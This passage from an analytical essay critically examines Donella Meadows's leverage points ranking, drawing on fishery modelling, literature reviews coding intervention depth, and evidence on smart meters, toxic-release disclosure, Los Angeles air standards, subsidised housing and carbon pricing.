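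Kiel and colleagues then held five focus groups on the EU food system, each with five to ten experts. Participants suggested 99 innovations, and each group chose one. The choices included alternative proteins and "true cost accounting", which would make food prices reflect damage to health and nature. None of the chosen innovations fitted the substitution pathway. Kiel and colleagues conclude that shallow approaches are not enough.

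The method makes that conclusion likely. Each participant had six votes and had to cast three for depth, so shallow innovations were at a disadvantage. The researchers also assigned the pathways themselves. They added suggestions that the experts had made but not selected when the experts' recommendations did not fill every category a pathway required.

The focus groups were more useful on the pace of change. Participants warned that suddenly removing farm subsidies could provoke a backlash, as it already had among European farmers. One suggested a sunset clause, which would set an end date in advance and give farmers time to adapt. Participants also expected a true cost scheme to raise food prices, so they wanted to keep food affordable for poorer households. Both ideas take into account how strongly people might resist a change, which the four depths alone do not cover.

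### Positive tipping points

A third explanation of how small causes produce large effects is the positive tipping point, a threshold beyond which reinforcing loops carry a beneficial change forward with little further pushing. Below the threshold, balancing loops pull the system back. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* therefore recommends weakening the loops that protect the old system and strengthening those that help the new one, so that a later push can tip the system.

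In 2013 the government introduced an extra carbon charge on fuel for power plants in Britain, and in April 2015 it nearly doubled the charge to about £18 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A coal plant that emitted 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour then paid about £16 per megawatt-hour, while a gas plant that emitted 0.4 tonnes paid about £7. The increase widened the gap between them by only about £4. But the two fuels already cost similar amounts, and gas was getting cheaper, so many gas plants became cheaper to run than coal plants. Coal's share of the UK's electricity fell from 22% in 2015 to 9% in 2016.

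A sharp response to a price doesn't show that a system has tipped, because the response might reverse when prices do. British coal plants earned less as they ran for fewer hours, and their owners closed most of them. When gas prices soared in 2021 and 2022, coal's share of Britain's electricity stayed at around 2%. Germany still had many coal plants and burned more coal during the same crisis.

The carbon charge was only one cause. Falling gas prices helped, EU air pollution rules had already closed some old coal plants, and in late 2015 the government said it intended to end coal power by 2025. Gas, also a fossil fuel, replaced much of the lost coal power. The charge also had to last long enough for plants to close. Some countries have passed carbon prices and then repealed them after lobbying by powerful interests.

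Meadows's caveat about parameters applies here, because the charge had leverage only while coal and gas were close in cost. The same £18 would have changed little if gas had cost twice as much as coal.

*Sensitive intervention points* (Mealy, Barbrook-Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing climate interventions by their likely impact, risks and ease of implementation. Unlike Meadows's list, this treats effect and ease of change separately. The options it identifies as promising include investing in clean technologies whose costs have fallen consistently, and having central banks assign a lower value to polluting assets that banks offer as collateral. Because depth is not one of the criteria, a subsidy can rank above a campaign to change an economy's goals.

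## The case against any general ranking

Sensitive intervention points are particular policies, whereas Meadows and the Leuphana group rank whole kinds of intervention. Such a ranking is a bold claim because it has to hold for systems as different as fisheries, tax codes and universities. Simple modelling gives one reason to doubt that it does.

### The same number in two fisheries

Suppose a bay can support 1,000 tonnes of fish. When fish are scarce, the stock grows by almost half each year, and growth slows to nothing as the stock nears 1,000 tonnes. If N is the stock in tonnes, its yearly growth is:

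0.5 × N × (1 − N/1,000)

Boats remove a share h of the stock each year, so the catch is h × N. The stock settles where growth equals catch. Dividing both by N gives 0.5 × (1 − N/1,000) = h, and therefore:

N = 1,000 × (1 − h/0.5)

Now suppose the harvest rate h rises by a tenth in two such bays, one with few boats and one with many.

| | Few boats | Many boats |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest rate, before and after | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
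| Stock once it settles (tonnes) | 800 → 780 | 200 → 120 |
| Yearly catch once it settles (tonnes) | 80 → 86 | 80 → 53 |

The stock falls by 2.5% in the first bay and by 40% in the second. The first bay's boats eventually catch slightly more fish, while the second bay's catch falls by a third. Raising the rate by a quarter instead would leave 750 tonnes in the first bay and no fish in the second. Yet the harvest rate is a parameter in both bays, and Meadows ranks parameters as the weakest item on her list.

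The bays are also hard to tell apart at first. Both yield 80 tonnes a year before the change. Just after it, boats in both bays land fish at a rate of 88 tonnes a year, and both stocks start to shrink by 8 tonnes a year. The bays differ in how many fish are left, which a list of intervention types can't show.

Part of the contrast comes from using percentages. Each extra 0.01 on the harvest rate removes 20 tonnes in either bay, so the two are equally sensitive by that measure. But a 10% change is four times as large for a rate of 0.40 as for a rate of 0.10, and the second stock is a quarter the size of the first, so the proportional loss is sixteen times as large. Even in a model with one equation, the leverage of a number depends on what the analyst chooses to measure.

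Some modellers build this dependence into their definitions. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) defines levers for individual states of a system. A state has a "critical lever" if changing some aspect of it reduces the number of other states the system can reach. Catching the last fish in a bay does this, because a stock of zero can't grow back.

Modellers can still rank variables within a single model. Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017), in *Controlling complex policy problems*, studied Forrester's world model using network controllability, a method for finding which variables someone would have to control in order to steer all the others. They found that steering the model to any possible state would require controlling 53% of its variables, though a reformer who wants one particular change may need to control fewer. They also ranked the variables by their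 importance for control, and found that high-ranked variables affected the model's behaviour significantly more than low-ranked ones. But this ranking covers only the variables in Forrester's model, so it can't be used to decide where to intervene in a fishery.

Leverage also depends on who is acting. Murphy points out that a policymaker can change a system's rules much more easily than a student activist can, so the activist may do better to look for a "local" leverage point within reach. That might be whatever would persuade the policymaker, which Murphy would call a leverage point for a leverage point. Murphy also notes that although Meadows's article has thousands of citations, the work building on it has not validated her ranking.

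### What a ranking could still be good for

A defender of the list can accept all of this and reply that the ranking describes a tendency. If most fisheries have few boats, someone who knows nothing else about a fishery should expect a small change in the harvest rate to do little. Meadows took roughly this view when she wrote that critical numbers are rarer than people think.

The reply is weak because people don't choose at random where to intervene. Suppose 90 of a country's 100 fisheries are like the first bay and 10 are like the second. If the fisheries ministry works on all 10 troubled fisheries and 10 of the others, the harvest rate matters a great deal in half of its cases but in only a tenth of the country's fisheries. A ranking that is right for the average system could therefore mislead the people most likely to use it.

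A better reply is that we need to explain why the second bay's harvest rate reached 0.40. If anyone may buy a boat and fish, the rate may creep back up after a minister lowers it to 0.25. A rule limiting the number of boats would address the cause. This is the Leuphana group's argument that deep characteristics constrain shallow ones, and it is convincing for open-access fisheries.

But the leverage of rules also depends on the state of the system. Suppose both bays replace their harvest rates with a fixed quota of 80 tonnes a year, which is what they already catch. Then a disease kills 10 tonnes of fish in each. In the first bay, the remaining 790 tonnes grow by about 83 tonnes a year, more than the quota, and the stock recovers. In the second, the remaining 190 tonnes grow by only 77 tonnes, less than the quota, so the stock shrinks until the fish are gone. Under the old rule, the boats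 there would have taken 40% of the 190 tonnes, which is 76, and the stock would have slowly recovered.

The modelling argument shows that anyone comparing numbers with rules needs to know the state of the system first. It doesn't show that numbers matter more. The ranking can still serve as a default for people who know very little about the system, and how good a default it is depends on how often it is right across many real systems.

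### The lever and the loop

Marcus Jenal objects to the lever metaphor in his newsletter essay *Stop Using Leverage Points*. He respects Meadows and finds her paper useful for understanding why systems work as they do, but he wouldn't call her twelve ideas leverage points. The lever comes from Newtonian physics, and he thinks the systems she describes follow a different logic, one of circular causation.

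The physics of levers supports his argument more than he says. If one arm of a lever is ten times as long as the other, a person can lift 100 kilograms with the effort of lifting 10, but the hand travels ten times as far as the load. The lever adds no energy, and the load stops when the hand does. A reinforcing loop, however, can continue after the initial push ends. After Germany raised its guaranteed price for solar power, manufacturers in several countries were responsible for most of the drop in the price of panels, and they kept making panels cheaper after Germany cut the guaranteed price again. Someone who pictures such a loop as a lever may wrongly expect to stay in control of the result.

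Jenal's other objection, about how people plan, comes from Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who wrote about feedback in minds and ecosystems. Bateson thought that people pursuing a purpose see only "arcs of circuits", the part of a loop that runs from their action to the result they want, and miss the part that runs back.

Jenal saw this happen at an international development agency working in an African country. The agency hired a university to draw detailed causal loop diagrams, and the researchers picked out variables that strongly influenced the whole system. To act on these variables, they cut out parts of the diagrams and redrew each as a results chain, a straight line of effects starting from the leverage point. Jenal thought this defeated the purpose of drawing the loops.

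A made-up farm programme shows how such a cut can mislead planners. In its results chain, cheaper fertiliser leads to bigger harvests, which lead to higher incomes. If harvests rise by 20%, the planners expect the farmers' revenue to rise by 20%. Each link in the chain is correct, but the planners have left out a feedback loop that starts when bigger harvests lower the local price of grain. If the price falls by 15%, revenue rises by only 2% (1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02), and disappointed farmers buy less fertiliser the next year.

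Supporters of leverage points can fairly reply that any plan has to start somewhere, and staff need to know what to do first. The agency's mistake was to throw away the map afterwards, and Jenal doesn't report how its projects turned out. If Meadows had called her list "places to intervene", the words of her subtitle, instead of "leverage points", it would still make the same claims in the same order.

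Wigboldus and Jochemsen (2020), in *Towards an integral perspective on leveraging sustainability transformations*, suggest a more useful repair. They report that participants at the 2019 Leuphana conference repeatedly noticed a mechanical way of thinking, in which people look for the right lever, adjust it and expect better results. They propose thinking instead of "leverage pathways", in which a reformer acts at one point, watches what happens and responds before acting at the next. In the farm programme, that would mean checking the price of grain after the first harvest before expanding the subsidy.

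Jenal ends with two passages from Meadows that he considers her most important. One recommends holding no paradigm as true, and the other suggests that power has less to do with pushing leverage points than with "letting go". The first is an odd choice for a critic of the list, since it describes the list's top item. The advice to let go is also hard to apply, because a fisheries minister who lets go in the bay with many boats has still chosen a harvest rate of 0.40.

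### Who defines the system, and who pays

The words "shallow" and "deep" are meant to describe where an intervention acts, but they also imply blame and praise. Abson and colleagues combine description and judgment in this way when they call the targets of many interventions "highly tangible, but essentially weak". Yet when governments tightened the limit on lead in petrol, they changed a standard, the kind of change Meadows ranks last, and the lead in children's blood fell sharply. If that counts as low leverage because the transport system otherwise worked as before, a health ministry has little reason to care about leverage.

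Wigboldus and Jochemsen also point out that the framework offers ways to change a system but no account of what ought to change or which changes are good. Their example is food fortification, the addition of nutrients to food. They would ask whether it works, whether a region could grow enough nutritious food itself, and whether fortified food would make people more dependent on foreign aid and powerful companies.

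Their remedy is a checklist of fifteen aspects of experience, from quantity to faith, developed by the Dutch philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd. They still find Meadows's order plausible because the two lists resemble each other at the top and bottom. They suggest that both thinkers had noticed something fundamental. The resemblance is weak support, since by their own account both lists began as intuitions. The checklist can also show that cheap meat and animal welfare are both at stake on a farm, but people still have to decide which matters more.

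A change in goals can also be for the worse. Blühdorn, Butzlaff and colleagues (2018), in *Transformation Research and Academic Responsibility*, argue that some research on transformation ignores what sociologists know about capitalist societies. They point to the influence of exclusionary, illiberal populist movements in economies that barely grow. If such a movement changed what a country's citizens want from their government, the change would be as deep as any the Leuphana group hopes for.

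A system's goals also depend on who draws its boundary, as with Ethiopia's protected forests. *The Dark Side of Transformation* (Blythe, Silver and colleagues, 2018) mentions a similar conflict over "blue carbon" projects, in which investors pay to protect mangrove forests. The World Forum of Fisher Peoples, which represents small-scale fishers, calls blue carbon a "false solution" that undermines their rights and livelihoods.

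Blythe and colleagues are mainly concerned with how officials and researchers talk about transformation. They identify five risks when people present it as inevitable or free of politics:

- It can move the burden onto vulnerable people. A British government project described migration as a "transformational" way to adapt to environmental change, which leaves the people who move to bear the cost of other people's emissions.
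- It can justify business as usual. Jacob Zuma built the programme of his last years as South Africa's president around "radical economic transformation". Bhorat and colleagues, whom Blythe's team cites, concluded that the phrase hid the self-enrichment of an elite around him.
- It can hide differences between people. A low-carbon transition that adds £200 to every household's yearly energy bill takes 2% of an income of £10,000, but only 0.2% of an income of £100,000.
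- It can leave no room for refusal. Pacific island nations have used international meetings to resist relocation and to put responsibility back on the countries that emit the most.
- It can ignore power, including the question of who decides how fast a change happens.

The risk of misreading refusal is a particular problem for Meadows's warning that systems resist change more at higher leverage points. A reformer who believes it can take angry protests as a sign that they have found a powerful leverage point, when the protesters may be right that the plan is unfair.

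These abuses are easier because the word "transformation" is vague. Kelman (2016), in *Transforming transformation*, complains that it has many definitions, which sometimes almost contradict one another. A minister can therefore promise transformation without saying which rule will change or who will lose by it.

Defenders of deep leverage can answer much of this. Shallow measures also have losers, and politicians hide those losses just as readily. A fuel tax only changes a number, but it costs a rural commuter more than someone who walks to work. Blythe's team identified risks by reviewing the literature and didn't measure how often talk of transformation harms anyone. Zuma's use of a slogan is no evidence about what happens when a government actually changes an economy's rules.

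The framework can even help expose the problem, as it did when researchers asked whose goals dominated farm policy in Jimma. Researchers can also apply the criticism to their own work. In *Recognizing the Dark Side of Sustainability Transitions*, Antadze and McGowan (2023) re-examined their earlier paper on how moral campaigners encourage transitions.

Blythe and colleagues want people who call for transformation to be open about its politics and to include those who doubt it. They don't want smaller ambitions and, like Abson's team, they worry about policies that treat symptoms and leave root causes alone.

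## Are most interventions shallow? What the reviews counted

That worry assumes that most policies treat symptoms. Meadows guessed that 90% to 99% of people's attention goes to parameters, but she hadn't counted. Since then, several teams have sorted the interventions in research papers, health reports and council plans by depth.

### 301 papers on food and energy

The largest of these counts came from the Leuphana project. In *Leverage points for sustainability transformation: a review on interventions in food and energy systems*, Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020) searched two databases for empirical articles published since 1990. They screened 1,906 records, downloaded 433 articles and kept 301, 129 about food and 172 about energy. Each article had to study or propose a specific intervention. The team recorded which of the four system characteristics each intervention targeted.

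The result was 41% parameters, 17% feedbacks, 37% design and 5% intent. The team describes these as shares of papers, but they are shares of codes, because one paper could have several codes and each was counted separately. If the average paper had two codes, about 10% of papers would have dealt with intent.

According to the abstract, researchers "rarely" address deep leverage points. This is hard to reconcile with the numbers, because the group itself classifies design as deep. The split is therefore 58% shallow to 42% deep, and only intent is rare. Elsewhere in the article, the team accepts that design received about as much attention as parameters.

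Dorninger and colleagues seem to arrive at "rarely" by discounting much of what they coded as design. The largest group of design codes concerned new knowledge, which they classed as information flows. They call this almost a natural bias, since scientists tend to recommend more science. Their list of deep points that need more attention includes goals, intent and rules, but not information flows.

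Information flows are one of three places within design. If they are the largest, they make up at least a third of its 37%, or about 12 percentage points. Counting them as shallow would raise the shallow share to at least 70%. That is reasonable because a paper that calls for more research on biogas does not necessarily get information to anyone who can act on it. But deep interventions could still be as much as 30% of the total, so "rarely" is a strong word for them. The text gives no separate percentage for rules.

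*Applying a systems thinking approach to evaluating the effectiveness of Africa's foodborne disease surveillance systems* (2025) draws the line higher, treating places 12 to 4 as shallow and only the top three as deep. By that definition, 95% of the codes in the food and energy papers are shallow. So the shallow share for the same 301 papers can be 58%, 70% or more, or 95%, depending on the definition of "deep".

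### Which researchers look where

Dorninger and colleagues also grouped the papers by scientific approach. They left depth out of the grouping so that they could test afterwards whether approach and depth were related.

| Approach | Papers | Typical subject | Where the interventions act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 52 | Generating energy, often in a laboratory | Mostly parameters |
| Technocratic | 125 | National energy policy and emissions | Parameters, feedbacks and design about equally, very rarely intent |
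| Sociopolitical | 88 | Local food security and behaviour | Design and intent more than average, few parameters |
| Social-ecological | 36 | Food production and damage to natural resources | The most even spread, with more feedbacks and intent than average |

The relationship is statistically clear, but it partly results from how papers are classified, since a paper on making a turbine more efficient will almost always count as a parameter. The relationship also means that the overall shares depend on which fields publish most. An engineer can write a paper on every improvement to a fuel cell, while a country may rewrite its energy law once a decade. With fewer engineering papers in the sample, the share of parameters would fall even if the interventions made in the world were the same.

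In 80% of cases, the researchers did not explicitly describe the intervention as transformative. Among those who did, 27% expected the transformation to come from a new technology, 20% from a new energy carrier (a fuel such as hydrogen), and only 15% from laws and policy. Even researchers who wanted to transform a system often expected the change to come from new equipment. The 80% figure is weaker evidence that interventions are shallow, because researchers can study a far-reaching change without calling it transformative.

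### Health reports and council plans

Public health researchers use a similar scheme, the Intervention Level Framework, which groups Meadows's twelve places into five levels: paradigm (1 and 2), goals (3), system structure (4 to 6), feedback and delays (7 to 9), and structural elements (10 to 12). These match the Leuphana group's four characteristics, except that the framework splits intent into paradigm and goals. In *Places to Intervene to Make Complex Food Systems More Healthy, Green, Fair, and Affordable*, Malhi, Karanfil and colleagues (2009) used the framework to sort the background material for a conference.

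*Systems science and obesity policy* (Johnston, Matteson and Finegood, 2014) applied it to 12 documents on obesity, nine of them from US and Canadian governments or health authorities. Most of the strategies tried to change what people eat or how much they exercise. Many of the documents also offered little on goals or on the connections between parts of the system. Only the second finding is about depth, since strategies to change diet can act at different depths. A ban on advertising sugary drinks to children, for example, changes a rule.

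In *Systems change for the social determinants of health*, Carey and Crammond (2015) coded 168 recommendations from five reports on health inequality. The reports ranged from Britain's Black Report of 1980 to a 2014 review for the World Health Organization. They coded 122 recommendations as structural elements (the shallowest level), 60 as system structure and 44 as feedback. Few recommendations would have changed rules, and none concerned self-organisation.

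The 122 recommendations are 73% of all recommendations, but this share isn't directly comparable with the 41% for food and energy, because Carey and Crammond could give one recommendation several codes. These three levels alone add up to 226 codes, and goals and paradigms add more, so structural elements make up less than 54% of the codes. Carey and Crammond also added networks of people to Meadows's entry on physical structure. As a result, 42 recommendations to connect agencies or services counted both as system structure and as structural elements.

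The advice became somewhat deeper over time. Recommendations to change parameters were less common in the later reports, and only later reports called for a change of paradigm. But a commission can recommend such a change much more easily than a government can carry it out, so this trend might not appear in actual policy.

Taheem, Woods-Townsend and colleagues (2022), in *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?*, examined the plans of ten English local authorities. They classified the actions under eleven of Meadows's places, leaving out the power to transcend paradigms because they thought a council was unlikely to attempt it. Most of the actions fell under numbers, the weakest place on her list, but two of the plans had actions at ten of the eleven places.

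That breadth is less impressive on a closer look. One excerpt that Taheem and colleagues placed under paradigms is a promise that a city "will be an active, healthy city" whose residents maintain a healthy weight. They marked such visions separately from statements identifying a flaw in the current paradigm, which few plans included. If a vision statement counts as an intervention, almost any council can reach the top of the list by adding a sentence to its plan.

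### Cities, conservation and a Nepalese food system

Angheloiu and Tennant (2020), in *Urban futures*, used Meadows's list to review research on making cities more sustainable. Their assessment was qualitative, so it doesn't give a comparable percentage. They found that researchers often call for systemic change but pay less attention to how to achieve it.

*Planning cities with nature for sustainability transformations* (2024) covers 71 European studies of urban planning and reports that they addressed deep points less often than shallow ones. For some questions, its coding scheme usefully distinguishes topics a study merely mentions from those it examines in depth. But the reviewers had predicted that planning research neglected deep points, then coded the studies themselves. An independent coder who didn't know the prediction would have made the result more convincing.

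Arponen and Salomaa (2023), in *Transformative potential of conservation actions*, took a standard list of 30 types of conservation action, from nest boxes to criminal prosecution, and judged where each could act. They did not count papers or projects. Most types could act at several depths, and public outreach could act at all twelve places. They rated laws as having strong potential at five places, more than any other type of action. Their results describe what conservationists could do, so they can't show where most conservation effort goes.

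*Leverage points for resilience* (Rosengren, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2025) presents a resilience pyramid that combines the four depths with three ways to withstand shocks: coping, adapting and transforming. The team identified eleven leverage points, five of them deep, from 39 interviews and two focus groups about food in western Nepal. The team suggested these points itself, with the pyramid in mind, so their even spread isn't evidence of what people in Nepal were already doing.

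| Source | What the researchers sorted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dorninger and colleagues | 301 papers on food and energy | 41% parameters, 17% feedbacks, 37% design, 5% intent (shares of codes) |
| Johnston and colleagues | Strategies in 12 obesity documents | Most aimed at diet and exercise |
| Carey and Crammond | 168 recommendations on health inequality | 73% structural elements, 26% feedback, 36% system structure (several codes each) |
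| Taheem and colleagues | Actions in the obesity plans of 10 English authorities | Most were numbers |
| Angheloiu and Tennant | Research on urban sustainability | More attention to outcomes than to means (no count) |
| *Planning cities with nature for sustainability transformations* | 71 studies of urban planning | Deep points less common than shallow ones |
| Arponen and Salomaa | 30 types of conservation action | Most could act at several depths |
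| Rosengren and colleagues | 11 proposed leverage points in western Nepal | 3 parameters, 3 feedbacks, 2 design, 3 intent |

### Would another coder get the same result?

All these results depend on how people sort interventions, which is often debatable. Carey and Crammond use a recommendation for good early education and childcare to illustrate both a paradigm, second from the top of Meadows's list, and a buffer, second from the bottom. They also dropped a global report from their sample because the depth of its recommendations varied by country. Providing good childhood education might need only a small adjustment in one country and a new paradigm in another.

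In the Nepalese study, two of the eleven leverage points fit two depths each. The team classed reallocating abandoned fields as a parameter because it changes a stock of farmland, but thought it could also count as intent if the fields went to landless people from marginalised groups. The team classed greater food self-sufficiency as intent, but it could equally be a parameter because it adds to the stock of food. Depending on how these two points are classified, between four and six of the eleven (36% to 55%) are deep.

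Teams also classify similar actions differently. Dorninger's team coded new knowledge as an information flow, which is deep. Carey and Crammond coded the evaluation of health programmes as a shallow point, a reinforcing loop, because evidence of success helps a programme grow. Rosengren's team also put research on climate-resilient crops under feedbacks. Each choice is defensible, but a difference in coding rules can look like a difference between fields.

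Meadows's text doesn't settle such cases. She included species' capacity to evolve in her category of self-organisation, so by her reasoning a nest box could be a deep intervention. Arponen and Salomaa noticed that this would put all conservation in the same category and make comparison pointless. They therefore reserved self-organisation for changes to social systems and their links with nature, and classed nest boxes mainly by their direct effect on bird populations.

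Researchers usually check a coding scheme by having two people apply it separately and measuring how often they agree beyond chance. Suppose two coders each assign one depth to every paper, in the same proportions as Dorninger's team. Even if they assigned the depths at random, they would agree on about 34% of papers (0.41² + 0.17² + 0.37² + 0.05² ≈ 0.34). If they actually agreed on 70%, they would have closed only a little over half the gap between chance and perfect agreement:

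(0.70 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.55

Dorninger and colleagues tested their scheme on 12 papers, refined it and cross-checked one another's coding, but they report no such figure. Carey and Crammond both coded the recommendations and discussed disagreements until they agreed. In Taheem's team, the first author did the coding and discussed it with the others. Discussion can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a different team would have reached the same answer.

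Broader categories make agreement easier but lose detail, so *The Public Health 12 framework* keeps all twelve places. The detail matters because the claim that researchers neglect deep points depends heavily on separating information flows from rules, and the four- and five-level schemes combine the two.

### What a share of shallow actions can mean

The reviews make a good case that researchers on food and energy seldom study interventions in goals and paradigms. They are much weaker evidence about where governments and companies put their effort. Only Taheem's team examined plans that public bodies had drawn up themselves, and the councils may not have spent their money as planned. A count of actions also gives a free school breakfast and a national sugar tax the same weight. Arponen and Salomaa raise this problem when they ask how to compare moving one species to a new site with the worldwide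 adoption of a new technology.

Even a perfect count of real interventions would be hard to interpret without knowing what share ought to be deep. A system has many more parameters than goals, and according to the Intervention Level Framework, changing a whole system takes many actions at the shallowest level. Suppose a hospital adopts the goal of keeping people well, instead of only treating them when they are ill. It rewrites three rules on how it funds its departments, then makes sixteen practical changes, such as hiring more nurses for home visits. A coder would record 80% parameters, 15% design and 5% intent, although the other changes all followed from the new goal. Dorninger's team found the same 5% share of intent in the food and energy papers.

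Counts can also make shallow actions look less important than they are. Arponen and Salomaa warn of this because they left most indirect effects out of their scheme. For example, a payment to landowners for protecting habitat counts mainly as a parameter, but it may also change how they think about their land. And if the hospital's home visits keep people well, a high share of shallow actions is not a fault, so the counts matter only if shallow actions are weak.

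## Do deeper changes have larger effects?

Meadows supported her ranking more with stories than with data, but four of her examples are specific enough to check against later research. She used an electricity meter and a register of toxic emissions to argue that new information can have a large effect. Her third example, the air in Los Angeles, was meant to show that standards achieve little. The fourth is Forrester's claim that a city does better with less subsidised housing.

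### An electricity meter in the front hall

The first example is a subdivision of identical houses. Some had the electricity meter in the basement and others in the front hall, where residents could watch it turn. Everyone paid the same price, but households with the meter in the hall used 30% less electricity. Meadows introduces this with "the story goes" and cites no study.

Field trials have found much smaller savings. *Information Strategies and Energy Conservation Behavior* (Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio, 2013) combined 156 trials with about 525,000 participants. The trials gave people information such as their past usage, comparisons with neighbours, energy-saving tips and home audits. Electricity use fell by 7.4% on average, but by only 2% in the most rigorous trials, which had a control group and adjusted for weather and household characteristics.

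Savings from feedback may also fade. In *Real-time Feedback and Electricity Consumption*, Houde, Todd and colleagues gave households access to live data on their electricity use. Consumption fell by 5.7% on average, but the reduction remained significant for at most four weeks.

Britain has come closest to repeating the story on a national scale. Energy suppliers there offer a free in-home display with each new smart meter. *Reviewing energy supplier evidence on impacts of smart metering* (Chan, Hardy and colleagues, 2023) examined 14 analyses by suppliers and judged seven good enough to combine. In the first year, households with smart meters used 3.43% less electricity than similar households without them. Four of the seven analyses came from one supplier, which also reported the largest savings. Counting those four as a single study reduces the estimate to 2.61%. Households chose whether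 to have a smart meter, so those who did may already have been more interested in saving energy. They also got advice and more accurate bills, so the savings can't be attributed to the display alone.

The new feedback loop seems to work, then, but its effect is about a tenth as large as in the story. Meadows's advice to deliver feedback in the right place and in a compelling form has more support. *Overcoming Salience Bias* describes a field experiment in which people who saw their energy and water use while showering used 22% less for that activity. Fang, Goette and colleagues (2020) found that people learned more about their energy use from home energy reports but didn't reduce it. Real-time feedback did reduce it, and adding the reports made that effect more than 50% larger.

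These trials show that information can work, but not that it works better than a change in price. Showing that requires comparing the two on the same kind of decision. *Meta-analysis on comparative impact of behavioral, information, and monetary interventions* (Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues, 2026) compares them for purchases of energy-efficient appliances, using 53 studies. The table shows the estimates on a standard scale, where zero means no effect and values this small are almost the same as correlations.

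| Intervention | Place on Meadows's list | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 6 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Energy labels | 6 | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Rebates | 12 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Subsidies | 12 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.16 |

Information did about as well as money, although Meadows ranks it six places higher. The true effects are probably smaller than these estimates, because many of the studies asked people what they would buy instead of recording what they bought. Research on household energy use is also mixed. Khanna and colleagues note that earlier reviews found larger effects from financial measures than from information, but Delmas and colleagues found that financial feedback and incentives led to a relative increase in energy use.

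Such comparisons also depend on the size of each intervention. A €20 rebate and a €200 rebate are both parameters, but the larger one will probably persuade more people to buy efficient fridges. A label costs a government very little, so if it has the same effect as a large rebate, it has more effect per euro. A fair test of the ranking would therefore have to compare interventions that cost the same.

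### The register of toxic emissions

From 1986, US law required many factories to publish their annual releases of certain toxic chemicals in the Toxic Release Inventory. The inventory set no limits and imposed no fines for polluting, but Meadows writes that emissions had fallen 40% by 1990. She credits corporate shame. One company cut its emissions by 90% just to get off a list of the top ten polluters.

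The law allowed factories to estimate their releases, so a new estimation method could lower reported emissions without any change in actual emissions. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, put the fall in reported releases at 46% over eleven years. If that figure and Meadows's are comparable, most of the fall came in the first few years, when factories were still learning how to fill in the forms.

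Factories that used less than a threshold amount of a chemical also didn't have to report it. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to study how such thresholds affect conclusions drawn from this kind of register. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,900. Its reported releases drop from 4,000 pounds to zero, even though it released only 100 pounds less.

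Even if the fall was real, we don't know how far emissions would have fallen without the register, because nobody collected the same data before it existed or from factories exempt from it. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, concludes that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but was not its only cause. A 1990 federal law also required regulators to limit many of the same chemicals, which makes the later declines even harder to attribute to the register. The register was cheap and probably helped, but we can't use the 40% fall as an estimate of its effect.

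### Los Angeles air and the case for standards

Meadows judged the standards in Los Angeles too harshly. In 1977 the region had 121 days with a first-stage smog alert, which officials declared when ozone reached 0.20 parts per million. In 1999, the year she published the longer essay, the region had none for the first time since the alerts began. Scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration later found that some pollutants from vehicles had fallen by about 98% since the 1960s, even though people in the area were burning roughly three times as much fuel.

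Health improved as the air became cleaner. In a study of 2,120 children in five southern Californian communities, 7.9% of those followed in the mid-1990s had clinically low lung function at age 15, compared with 3.6% of those followed from 2007 to 2011. The study had no comparison region where the air had not become cleaner, but the improvement was greater where pollution fell more.

The region still violates the federal ozone standard on many days each year, and its transport system still depends on cars. The standards changed the system's behaviour a great deal if "behaviour" means what people breathe, but only a little, as Meadows would predict, if it means how people travel.

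Meadows's caveat covers parameters that set off something higher on the list, but she used strict standards as an example of parameters that don't. A defender of the ranking who argued that the standards became more than numbers when they forced carmakers to adopt catalytic converters would therefore be disagreeing with her example.

### Forrester's city

In his 1969 book *Urban Dynamics*, Forrester modelled a city with a fixed area of land. Cheap housing attracts poor people from elsewhere and takes up land that employers could have used. Jobs per resident fall until the city is so unattractive that people stop moving in. Forrester therefore recommended demolishing some slum housing each year and making room for businesses. Meadows accepts the result and writes that even low-income residents are better off when there is less subsidised housing.

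Critics objected that the model leaves out what happens beyond the city. It assumes that the outside world can supply and absorb any number of people, and it stops counting anyone who leaves. If a demolition programme pushes 10,000 poor residents into the next town, the model can show an improvement in the city even if all of them are worse off. Forrester had also relied heavily on conversations with people who had run or studied cities, including a former mayor of Boston, instead of fitting the model to data from real cities.

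Meadows's evidence that Forrester was right is that "those projects are being torn down in city after city". Demolition shows that officials had given up on the buildings, but not that subsidised housing harms cities. Eric Chyn's 2018 study of Chicago is more informative, because it compared children whose public housing blocks were demolished with children from similar blocks nearby that stayed up. The displaced children were 9% more likely to have a job as adults and earned 16% more. But their families received vouchers to rent elsewhere, which are also a housing subsidy, so the result is evidence against concentrating poor families in tower blocks, not against helping them with rent.

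Rebecca Diamond and Tim McQuade tested the effect of new subsidised housing more directly in 2019, by comparing house prices very close to new developments with prices slightly further away. In low-income neighbourhoods, the developments raised nearby prices by about 6.5% and reduced crime. In richer areas with few minority residents, they lowered prices by about 2.5%. The effect depends on the neighbourhood, so less subsidised housing is not always better.

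This example would fit Meadows's ranking poorly even if Forrester had been right. The number of subsidised homes is a parameter, or at most a physical stock, so he would have found a powerful leverage point near the bottom of her list.

### Carbon prices and cigarette taxes

The strongest evidence that parameters matter comes from prices. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and emissions trading schemes. The evaluations estimated what emissions would have been without the scheme, for instance by comparing firms that had to pay with similar firms that did not. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions, even though most of the prices were low. The statistically significant reductions ranged from 5% to 21%, or from 4% to 15% after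 correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger effects.

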